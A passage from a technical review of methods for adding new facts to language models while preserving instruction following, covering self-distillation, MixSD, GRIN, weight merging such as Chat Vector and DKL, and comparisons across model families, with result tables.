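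Part of the benefit comes from having the student write its own answers. In the tool-use experiment, training on fixed answers from the same teacher, as in the 2024 method, beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the on-policy version. The general size of this benefit is uncertain. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared on-policy and offline training with extra information in the teacher's prompt. On one task, the on-policy version scored only about 2% higher on IFEval.

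SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long, because the student has to generate answers during training. SDFT also depends on how well the model uses information in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from SDFT than from fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored four and seven points higher with SDFT. Some trained models began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, which they had copied from the teacher. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

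### Harm to reasoning models

Self-distillation can damage models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. They tested the models on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Before | After |
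|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

A teacher that has the solution can answer without hesitating, so it gives a low probability to words like "wait" or "maybe" that the student writes when it starts to check its work. Training therefore discourages those words, and the student learns to be brief and confident like the teacher, even though it won't have the solution at test time. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They did worse than the originals at around 32,000 tokens, where the original models gained most from checking and revising.

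Kaur and colleagues used a larger teacher to show that the teacher's access to solutions caused the damage. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its teacher, Qwen3-8B, had no solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher had them. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. Turning off the student's reasoning during training avoided almost all of the damage. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 59.0% with reasoning turned back on for the test.

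Another remedy is to adjust the teacher's internal activations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering the Teacher* to encourage reconsideration and discourage references to a solution the student can't see. This improved accuracy over ordinary self-distillation and returned both behaviours to their original rates.

The damage isn't universal. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with answers that contained no reasoning. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its responses by only 9%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5% and shortened responses by 29%. The medical questions may have needed less checking and backtracking than competition mathematics. Looking up a returns period needs even less, so knowledge injection mainly endangers the model's reasoning on other tasks. Neither experiment measured that reasoning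 after teaching the model new facts.

### MixSD

*MIXSD* starts from the idea that a model forgets because it has to imitate text it would hardly ever write. Its method, MixSD, has the original model write the training answers, using two versions of the prompt. The expert version contains the correct answer and the naive version contains only the question. For each token, the method chooses one version at random:

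$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p_0(\cdot\mid q, a, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda,\\ p_0(\cdot\mid q, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda. \end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the correct answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens written so far, whichever version produced them. The expert version supplies the fact, and the naive version keeps the wording close to what the model would normally write. Some naive tokens will be wrong, so a large $\lambda$ makes the fact harder to learn. The developer then trains on the mixed answers, computing the loss only on the answer tokens, as usual.

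The researchers taught three Qwen3 models invented facts from the smaller version of KGFACT. Each cell gives recall of the trained facts, followed by the average score on five tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
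| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0$ | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the largest model learned nearly all the facts and kept its general scores, but the smallest still lost 16 points. On the smallest model, on-policy self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that small models make poor teachers. But when the researchers taught the same model arithmetic rules instead of facts, self-distillation kept its general average at 42.8%, compared with 3.2% for fine-tuning.

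MixSD forgot less than the on-policy method on these facts, even though its answers come from the original model and so stop being on-policy as soon as the weights change. This is some evidence against the view that a student must write its own training text. Forgetting seems to depend instead on how improbable the training text is. In ordinary fine-tuning data, 27% to 42% of the tokens had a probability below about 1 in 3,000 under the original model, compared with 4% to 8% in MixSD's data with $\lambda$ at 0.3.

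The direction of the weight changes also mattered more than their size. The researchers estimated which weights most affected the original model's predictions on general tests. Forgetting correlated much more strongly with how far training had changed those weights (0.56 to 0.82) than with the total change (0.02 to 0.34). This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on invented place names.

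The recall scores cover only the trained questions, so they don't measure whether the models could use the facts in other ways. None of the five general tests measures instruction following, so the models might have become worse at obeying a word limit or a required format.

### Reinforcement learning with a supplied answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares a group of the model's own answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Because the training text is on-policy, it should limit forgetting, but the method can't teach a fact the model never guesses. Hou and colleagues confirmed this on BLANK, their benchmark of unfamiliar subjects, where Qwen3-4B averaged 1.8% accuracy after training with GRPO, a standard algorithm.

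Their own method, GRIN, adds a correct answer to each group. It is called mixed-policy because the group contains both the model's answers and a supplied one. Training depends on each answer's advantage,

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R,$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar R$ is the average for the group. The model can earn up to 2 points, with 0.5 for the right format, up to 0.5 for overlap with the correct answer and 1 for containing its key word. Suppose eight attempts earn only the format points and the supplied answer earns 2. The average is $(8 \times 0.5 + 2)/9 = 0.67$, so the supplied answer has an advantage of 1.33 and each attempt has −0.17. Training pulls the model towards the supplied answer. Once all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the pull stops.

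Earlier mixed-policy methods scaled this pull by the model's probability of giving the supplied answer. That probability is close to zero for an unknown fact, so the pull almost vanished. GRIN removes the scaling. The table compares GRIN with the strongest supervised method on BLANK, in percent.

| Training | Single fact | Several facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest supervised method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
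| GRIN with supervised training in its last stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| No training, source page in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

GRIN recalled single facts about as well as the supervised method and was far better at using them. Its inference score came within five points of what the original model scored when given the source page in the prompt. The method in the second row used the same questions and answers as GRIN, so the data alone can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from practice in reasoning, because GRIN prompted the model to recall relevant facts before answering. The advantage was smaller on Llama-3.2-3B, where GRIN averaged 30.5% on COUNTER, the benchmark of altered facts, and the best supervised method averaged 27.2%.

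Hou and colleagues didn't test how GRIN affects instruction following or other general abilities. GRIN begins with five passes of ordinary answer-only training on short QA pairs, the kind of training that badly damaged instruction following in Shi and colleagues' models. The later reinforcement stage includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which Hou and colleagues set at least 50 times higher than usual because they saw large changes in the weights early in training. That penalty may protect some of the model's behaviour. But if the reference is the model produced by the first stage, the penalty can't restore what that stage damaged.

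## Combining weights to keep both facts and behaviour

Weight merging combines the weights of two related models by arithmetic. Once a developer has trained one model on the new facts, adding them to the other takes minutes, whereas replay and distillation both need extra training to protect a model's behaviour.

### Weight changes as vectors

A model's weights form a vector, or long list of numbers. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a further-trained version gives a task vector, which shows how much training changed each weight. *Souper-Model* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues, who changed models' behaviour by adding and subtracting task vectors.

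Suppose a model has only two weights.

| Model or vector | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Instruct model | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Base model trained on new facts | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Behaviour vector (instruct minus base) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge vector (fact-trained minus base) | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Merged model (base plus both vectors) | 3.2 | 2.5 |

If $\theta_B$, $\theta_I$ and $\theta_K$ are the weights of the base, instruct and fact-trained models, the merged weights are

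$$\theta_B + (\theta_I-\theta_B) + (\theta_K-\theta_B) = \theta_I + (\theta_K-\theta_B) = \theta_K + (\theta_I-\theta_B).$$

A developer can therefore add the knowledge vector to the instruct model or the behaviour vector to the fact-trained model and get the same result. Jindal and colleagues added the behaviour vector to the model they had trained on news articles. The choice matters only if the developer scales one of the vectors up or down.

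Adding the weights doesn't guarantee that the abilities add up, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Let $\tau_I$ and $\tau_K$ be the behaviour and knowledge vectors, and let $f$ be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. For small changes,

$$f(\theta_B+\tau_I+\tau_K)-f(\theta_B)\approx \Delta_I+\Delta_K+\tau_I^{\top}H\,\tau_K,$$

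where $\Delta_I$ and $\Delta_K$ are the effects each vector would have alone, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. The last term is the interference between the vectors. Merging works well when it is small. In the example, the two vectors push the second weight in opposite directions, so the merged model ends up below the base model's value even though instruction tuning had raised it.

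### Merge operators

Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of two models:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_K+\alpha\,\theta_I = \theta_B+(1-\alpha)\,\tau_K+\alpha\,\tau_I.$$

A halfway merge therefore contains only half of each vector. In the example it gives (2.6, 2.75).

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two weight vectors instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the merged weights are

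$$\theta=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_K+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_I.$$

Linear interpolation halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either vector, while SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length as both. The two methods give nearly the same result when two models' weights point in nearly the same direction.

TIES combines task vectors by setting the smallest changes to zero, choosing the dominant sign for each weight, and averaging only the changes with that sign. If one vector would raise a weight by 0.3 and another would lower it by 0.1, TIES raises the weight by 0.3, while simple addition raises it by 0.2.

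DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random share $p$ of the changes in a task vector to zero and enlarges the others to compensate:

$$\tau'_j=\frac{m_j\,\tau_j}{1-p},$$

where $m_j$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With $p$ at 0.9, two vectors thinned in this way both change a given weight only 1% of the time, so they collide less often. According to *Souper-Model*, the inventors of DARE could drop 90% to 99% of the changes without hurting performance.

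*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that plain averaging can beat the more elaborate combination of DARE and TIES in some settings.

### Chat Vector

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a behaviour vector to avoid repeating instruction tuning in a new language. They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the vector, which is the weights of Llama 2 Chat minus those of Llama 2. GPT-4 scored the merged model's answers to 80 translated questions at 7.0 out of 10. Tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 instruction examples instead gave 6.1, and using both methods gave 7.4. With a different Chinese version of Llama, tuning alone scored 7.6 and the vector alone 7.1, but the combination again scored highest.

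The vector also preserved behaviour that the new tuning damaged. In a test of 7-billion-parameter models on the English questions, Llama 2 Chat scored 7.9. The Chinese model scored 1.6 after tuning on Chinese instructions and 7.0 with the vector.

Huang and colleagues also report that merging preserved the model's knowledge, but their evidence is weak. On a multiple-choice exam in Traditional Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% before they added the vector and 26.9% afterwards. Both scores are close to chance, so the model had shown almost no knowledge that merging could damage.

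### DKL

Bhushan and colleagues designed DKL for small document collections. It trains the facts into the base model and adds the resulting knowledge vector to the instruct model:

1. Replace the base model's token embeddings with the instruct model's. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. If the model has a separate output layer, replace that too.
2. Train a LoRA adapter on the documents and on QA pairs containing half as many words, with the loss on every token.
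3. Add the adapter to the instruct model, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Use validation questions to choose the factor.

If $\Delta$ is the adapter's update, the final weights are $\theta_I+\alpha\Delta$. Swapping the embeddings lets the adapter train on the same input representations it will receive in the instruct model. This matters because instruction tuning can introduce chat-template markers that the base model has never learned to use.

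The table gives closed-book accuracy on RedBook 1, the five-chapter technical manual. RAFT and PA-RAG are the methods that rely on QA pairs.

| Method | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 15.5 | 18.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| RAFT | 18.4 | 16.5 | 60.1 | 56.9 |
| PA-RAG | 18.5 | 20.0 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Chat Vector | 23.5 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
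| DKL | 24.5 | 25.4 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

Both merging methods beat both QA-based methods on all four models. DKL leads Chat Vector by at most 2.3 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. The small models gained much less than the large ones. The small models' percentages also appear to come from the original 425 test questions, while the large models answered the 313 that remained after filtering, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

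The merging methods differed more on two other collections, but only for Mistral. On a second manual, Mistral scored 41.0% with DKL and 29.8% with Chat Vector. On the QuALITY articles, where uneven QA coverage had hurt RAFT and PA-RAG, it scored 25.8% with DKL and 11.7% with Chat Vector. Llama scored 34.9% with DKL and 33.5% with Chat Vector on the second manual, and 12.7% with both on QuALITY.

Much of DKL's gain on RedBook 1 came from the QA pairs. A version trained on the documents alone scored about 61% overall, calculated from the chapter accuracies that Bhushan and colleagues report. The documents therefore account for about 7 of the 20 points that Mistral gained, and the QA pairs for the other 13. Adding pairs from only the first three chapters raised overall accuracy to about 73%. Merging reduces the need for complete QA coverage, but raw documents are still hard to learn from.

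The value of the embedding swap is less certain. Without it, Mistral's closed-book accuracy fell by only one point, but its accuracy when the search system had returned the wrong passages fell from 79.3% to 73.1%. Qwen3-0.6B's closed-book accuracy fell from 25.4% to 11.8% without the swap. Chat Vector doesn't swap embeddings either, but it scored 23.3% on the same model, so the missing swap can't fully explain the drop. Swapping only the 50 embeddings that differed most between the base and instruct versions of Mistral worked about as well as swapping them all, which is consistent with a few special tokens causing most of the mismatch.

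Bhushan and colleagues present DKL as a way to add knowledge without damaging instruction following, but they didn't run IFEval or any other test of instruction following. On the five tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge they did run, Llama averaged 19.8 both before and after DKL, compared with 18.9 after RAFT and 18.7 after PA-RAG. Tests like these can miss a large loss of instruction following, as Shi and colleagues' results showed for MMLU.

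Some indirect evidence suggests that DKL preserved useful behaviour. When the search system found the right passage on QuALITY, DKL raised Mistral's accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 83.9%, whereas RAFT and PA-RAG lowered it. The merged model could still read and use a document in its prompt, but this doesn't show whether it would follow instructions such as a word limit.

### The clinical merge

In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured IFEval after a merge. They merged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GatorTronLlama, a version of the Llama-3.1-8B base model trained on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. The table shows selected results, in percent. A higher $t$ means the merged model is closer to the instruct model.

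| Model | Medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 69.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| SLERP, $t = 0.4$ | 70.4 | – |
| SLERP, $t = 0.7$ | 69.7 | 51.7 |

At $t = 0.7$, the merged model kept 98.3% of the instruct model's IFEval score. Producing nine merges took 40 minutes on one processor, while tuning the clinical model on 409,593 medical instructions took more than 18 hours.

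This is good evidence that merging can give a heavily trained base model most of an instruct model's ability to follow instructions. But the instruct model's score is low. The same model scored 74.2% on IFEval in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, so Lyu and colleagues' test setup may have measured only part of its ability.

The study provides much less evidence about whether new facts survive. Even after training on so much medical text, GatorTronLlama scored only half a point above the ordinary instruct model on the medical tests, so there was little measured gain to preserve. These tests cover general medicine, not the contents of particular documents.

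It is also unclear why both merged models scored higher on the medical tests than either of their parent models. One possibility is that weakening the behaviour vector makes existing knowledge easier to retrieve. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which moving only part of the way from the base model to the instruct model improved question answering without adding new facts.

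### Strong training, cautious merging

A developer can also train the instruct model directly and then interpolate back towards its original weights. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, did this at Thomson Reuters with two large Qwen models. They trained on 200 billion tokens, split about equally among the company's documents, synthetic text based on those documents, and general replay data. They then merged each trained model with the version they had started from, and applied preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

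LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training were tried during development to limit forgetting. Each method reduced the damage to general ability but weakened learning of the new domain by a similar amount. After the later tuning stages, none of these models was better on either measure than one that had skipped the document training.

Chen and colleagues then varied three settings together while keeping the later tuning budget fixed:

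- the learning rate, from 0.000002 to 0.00002
- the amount of training text, from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens
- the share of the trained model in the merge, from 10% to 100%.

Training strength, defined as the learning rate multiplied by the number of tokens, varied a hundredfold. The best results came from strong training followed by a merge that kept relatively little of the trained model. These merged models did better on both the new domain and general ability than models trained more gently.

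Scaling down a large update after training is therefore different from training a small one. The gentler runs may have stopped before the model learned much beyond the style of the new text, while the longer runs may also have stored its content. Scaling down the whole change might then preserve more content for the same amount of damage. Chen and colleagues' sweep doesn't test this explanation.

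The finished large model scored 91.4% on a group of instruction-following tests, compared with 85.6% for the original Qwen model. This gain can't be credited to merging alone, because preference tuning and reinforcement learning came afterwards. The sweep results are also averages over general tests, with no separate score for instruction following. A developer with a few hundred documents would have far less text and might find that a different combination works best.

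### Merging compared with self-distillation

*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that a model should learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. It compares self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and a merging method called grafting. Like DKL, grafting trains an earlier version of the model, called the donor, then scales the resulting change in weights and adds it to the finished model.

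A toy model illustrates why an earlier version might be a better place to learn. Suppose a network has one part for an old task and another for a new task, and it sends a share $\varepsilon$ of each new example through the old part. The ratio of the training signal in the old part to that in the new part is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If heavy training on the old task has raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.67, so new training disturbs the old part of the finished model much more. Real networks don't divide so neatly into old and new parts, but in a related measurement, Wu and colleagues found that grafting changed the finished model's most sensitive weights less than direct fine-tuning did.

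For facts, grafting also uses a mask. The researchers estimated $F_j$, how strongly the finished model's predictions on old tasks depend on weight $j$. If $\Delta_j$ is the proposed change to that weight, its score is

$$s_j=F_j\,\Delta_j^2.$$

They removed the changes with the highest scores before adding the others.

The knowledge experiment used Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the donor. The researchers invented 1,125 facts about 200 entities and wrote each as a question-answer pair in eight wordings. They trained with each method on a mix of these 9,000 pairs and 1,533 worked mathematics solutions, then tested recall with new wordings. They measured forgetting on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

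Grafting taught nearly all the facts and kept mathematics scores at or above the original level. With one version of the mask, the model recalled 99.5% of the facts after only 0.1% of the directions in the update were removed. Fine-tuning taught the facts equally well but caused forgetting. Self-distillation preserved mathematics scores but taught fewer facts. In a test with Qwen3-8B, grafting trained about ten times faster than self-distillation, because generating answers took roughly 90% of each self-distillation step.

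The researchers allowed the same interpolation back towards the original model for every method, so none had an unfair advantage from it. In a separate experiment on hard mathematics problems, interpolation alone removed self-distillation's advantage over fine-tuning. Part of that advantage may therefore have come from changing the model less, which a developer can do with less compute by interpolating.

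But the experiment measured how well the model retained mathematical ability, not instruction following. The training mixture contained mathematics, and the researchers used mathematics prompts to decide which changes the mask should remove, so grafting was set up to protect the ability they tested. To protect instruction following, a developer would presumably estimate the mask from general instructions, but the paper doesn't test this.

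The result is also weak evidence about distillation as a repair method. Wu and colleagues used self-distillation to teach the facts, whereas Thinking Machines used distillation to restore behaviour afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' version, unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the model had the source material in its prompt when it wrote the training answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model was also small for a method that relies on it being a good teacher. The comparison weakens the case for using self-distillation to add facts to a small reasoning model, but leaves open whether a merged model would benefit from distillation afterwards.

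It did find that self-distillation taught many more facts with the forward divergence than with the reverse one, which supports the earlier account of the two.

### When merging fails

Chat Vector and DKL both need the base model that the instruct model was trained from, so neither works with Phi-4-mini, which has no released base version. Interpolating a trained instruct model back towards its original weights doesn't need a base model, but it requires training the instruct model on the facts, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest does more damage than training the base model.

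The models also need matching weights. Huang and colleagues used a Chinese version of Mistral with a larger vocabulary, so its embeddings no longer matched those of Mistral's instruct model. They left the embeddings out of the merge and added the rest of the vector at half strength. The merged model scored 7.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the developer's own instruct version.

Conflicting updates are harder to fix. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged eight versions of the same model, each trained on a different language task, and found large performance losses with all five merging methods it tried. Adding one knowledge vector to one instruct model should cause fewer conflicts. The risk of conflict would grow if a company added a new vector for every batch of documents.

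TIES and DARE should reduce conflicts between weight changes, but they can also remove changes that matter. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) measured IFEval scores after merging agents trained by reinforcement learning. TIES and DARE reduced instruction following more than the paper's own method did, especially on Llama-3.2-3B.

A behaviour vector carries everything that differs between the two models, including habits the developer may not want. In some of Huang and colleagues' tests, a merged Chinese model answered mostly in English. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens, mostly about Hong Kong or in Chinese, and added behaviour vectors from Qwen's instruct models. The merged 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, like the original instruct model, instead of the Cantonese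 the researchers wanted.

Merging can work well for one model and less well for a larger one in the same family. Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter merge scored about 3% higher than the official Qwen model on their tests of Hong Kong and general knowledge. Their 30-billion-parameter merge scored about 3% lower than the official model of that size, mainly because of the English MMLU questions, where around 4% of its answers had trouble ending. The two merges used different kinds of instruct model, so size may not be the cause.

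The strength of the merge can matter as much as the method. Halving the behaviour vector made Huang and colleagues' model answer in Chinese again, but its score for answer quality fell from 7.1 to 4.6, and the share of unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When they tuned the model on Chinese instructions before merging, halving the vector restored Chinese answers without reducing answer quality.

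Lyu and colleagues also found that medical scores peaked at a merge ratio partway between the two models, while IFEval scores levelled off or fell slightly as the merge came close to the instruct model. Bhushan and colleagues describe the best scale and stopping point for DKL as highly sensitive to the data, and they know of no reliable way to predict either. When they merged models saved throughout a 60-epoch run, accuracy peaked partway through the run and then declined.

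Even a successful merge may lose some of what the model learned. In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens of company filings, then merged it with the original using TIES. The merge recovered much of the lost general ability but reduced accuracy on a financial classification task, though accuracy stayed well above the original model's. They recommend further tuning after the merge to restore more of the original behaviour.

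Merging takes little compute, so a developer can try many ratios, but each candidate needs tests of both recall and behaviour. Kou and colleagues measured both in their experiments with merged models, which makes their results more useful here than those of Bhushan and colleagues, who measured recall of new documents but didn't run IFEval. Lyu and colleagues did run IFEval, but without testing recall of particular documents.

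## Gains and losses across model families

Kou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model families. They trained four small instruct models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, on the same two document collections and tested both recall and instruction following. The models differed widely in how much they learned and how much of their instruction following they lost. But models from different families also differ in size, prior knowledge and earlier tuning, and a single learning rate may suit some of them better than others.

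### Two collections and three stages

One collection came from Common Corpus, an open set of pretraining text, and the other from CCI, a Chinese dataset. A generator picked a concept from each chunk of text, wrote a question that named it, and answered the question using the chunk. After filtering, the training data had 14,258 question-answer pairs from Common Corpus and 10,926 from CCI. The answers were whole paragraphs, and the published token counts imply an average of roughly 220 to 300 tokens per pair.

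The simplest training was three passes over these pairs with answer-only loss. Kou and colleagues compared it with their own method, which has three stages:

1. Inject: the model trains on the documents inside the chat template. It continues a document from its opening, rebuilds it from a summary or outline, or writes it out after a short reading instruction.
2. Align: the model trains on the QA pairs for three passes.
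3. Recover: the developer merges the result with the original instruct model.

For the last stage, they made 12 merges of each model, using four merge operators at three strengths each. They compared the merges on questions set aside from the training data. A merge qualified if it came within one point of the QA-trained model's domain accuracy, beat that model's average on the three general tests, and fell more than a point below it on at most one of those tests. They took the qualifying merge with the highest domain accuracy, using the general average to decide between scores less than a point apart.

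This rule compares each merge with the QA-trained model, which has already lost much of its instruction following, so a merge can qualify without recovering most of the loss.

| Collection and model | Domain, original | Domain, QA only | Domain, staged | IFEval, original | IFEval, QA only | IFEval, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, Llama | 11.2 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 |
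| Common Corpus, Phi | 13.1 | 24.4 | 34.1 | 77.2 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| Common Corpus, Qwen | 34.3 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 84.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Common Corpus, SmolLM3 | 15.3 | 32.1 | 37.5 | 77.1 | 35.6 | 40.3 |
| CCI, Llama | 29.2 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 77.1 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| CCI, Phi | 27.3 | 40.2 | 39.7 | 77.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| CCI, Qwen | 70.6 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 84.8 | 45.6 | 76.1 |
| CCI, SmolLM3 | 34.1 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 77.1 | 41.7 | 57.4 |

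QA training lowered IFEval scores in all eight cases, by 16 to 42 points. On both collections, Llama gained the most domain accuracy, followed by SmolLM3, Phi and Qwen. Llama also lost the least on IFEval on both collections, while SmolLM3 lost the most on Common Corpus and Qwen lost the most on CCI.

The staged method raised domain accuracy over QA training in seven of the eight cases, and by 3.6 points on average across all eight. It also scored higher on IFEval in every case, but in seven it recovered less than half of the points lost in QA training. The exception was Qwen on CCI, which regained 30.5 of the 39.2 lost points.

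Phi's IFEval score after QA training is 47.8 for both Common Corpus and CCI, which could be a copying error or a coincidence. The original Llama and SmolLM3 models also share a score, 77.1. The MMLU and conversation scores in Phi's two rows differ, so nobody copied the whole row. The supplement repeats the Common Corpus score but doesn't confirm the CCI one. The general finding doesn't depend on this number, because Phi's merged and pruned versions for CCI scored only 51.6 to 56.7.

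Kou and colleagues ran each training once and sampled the answers to the domain questions without a fixed seed. The second collection partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. A gap of 10 or 20 points on both collections is unlikely to be chance, but a lead of two or three points on one collection could easily be.

### What the document stage added

Before merging, models trained on the documents and then on QA pairs scored 0.4 to 7.7 points higher on domain questions than models trained on QA pairs alone. Phi gained the most and Qwen on CCI gained the least. Merging then erased all of Phi's improvement on CCI, lowering its domain accuracy from 46.3% to 39.7%.

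The best choice of document exercises varied by model. Kou and colleagues tried each exercise alone and two mixtures of all three. One mixture was best for Llama and Phi on both collections, while Qwen did best on CCI with the reading instruction alone. Most of these differences are small, though. The mixture that suited Llama and Phi was best or within a point of the best in seven of the eight cases, so a developer could reasonably start with it for any of these models. The recipe Kou and colleagues selected for each model was also the one that scored highest on the test questions, so the results probably overstate the staged method's performance slightly.

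Some runs trained the instruct model on raw documents instead of exercises, then on the same QA pairs. The table compares these runs with QA training alone and with the best document exercises before merging.

| Collection and model | Domain, QA only | Domain, raw documents then QA | Domain, exercises then QA | IFEval, QA only | IFEval, raw documents then QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, Llama | 35.5 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 54.2 | 43.5 |
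| Common Corpus, Phi | 24.4 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 47.8 | 43.3 |
| CCI, Llama | 53.0 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 29.0 |

On Common Corpus, training on raw documents added about as much knowledge as training on the exercises. On CCI, raw documents added nothing to what Llama learned from the QA pairs, and they halved its remaining instruction following. The paper doesn't give IFEval scores for the small models after the exercises but before the merge, so it is unclear whether the exercises reduced instruction following less than raw text did.

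Because the document stage adds training, Kou and colleagues gave some models extra passes over the QA pairs until they had processed about as many tokens as the staged models. With 14 passes, Llama reached 40.4% on Common Corpus, compared with 36.5% for the staged method, but its IFEval score was seven points lower. On CCI, 21 passes left Llama's domain accuracy unchanged and cut its IFEval score from 61.2% to 45.3%, whereas 11 passes raised Qwen's IFEval score from 45.6% to 56.1%. Repetition had no consistent effect on behaviour, even within one family.

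### The same remedy in different families

On Common Corpus, Kou and colleagues also tested remedies that other researchers had proposed. Each cell gives domain accuracy followed by IFEval.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 / 77.1 | 13.1 / 77.2 | 34.3 / 84.8 | 15.3 / 77.1 |
| QA pairs | 35.5 / 54.2 | 24.4 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 51.1 | 32.1 / 35.6 |
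| QA pairs with LoRA | 22.5 / 64.0 | 18.0 / 70.6 | 31.3 / 68.2 | 15.5 / 66.3 |
| QA pairs with replay | 30.8 / 56.7 | 24.7 / 48.7 | 42.8 / 69.7 | 33.6 / 53.1 |
| SDFT | 39.9 / 58.4 | 32.9 / 43.2 | 44.1 / 55.9 | 36.5 / 49.8 |
| QA pairs, then pruning | 22.3 / 75.3 | 17.1 / 56.4 | 41.2 / 83.8 | 24.7 / 71.0 |
| Documents and QA pairs, then pruning | 22.4 / 74.5 | 16.9 / 53.8 | 44.1 / 82.6 | 26.1 / 69.4 |
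| Staged method | 36.5 / 60.2 | 34.1 / 49.0 | 50.5 / 59.8 | 37.5 / 40.3 |

Replacing a quarter of the QA pairs with general instructions (replay) regained 18.6 IFEval points for Qwen and 17.5 for SmolLM3 without lowering domain accuracy, but only 2.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Phi. For Qwen and SmolLM3, replay alone protected instruction following better than the staged method.
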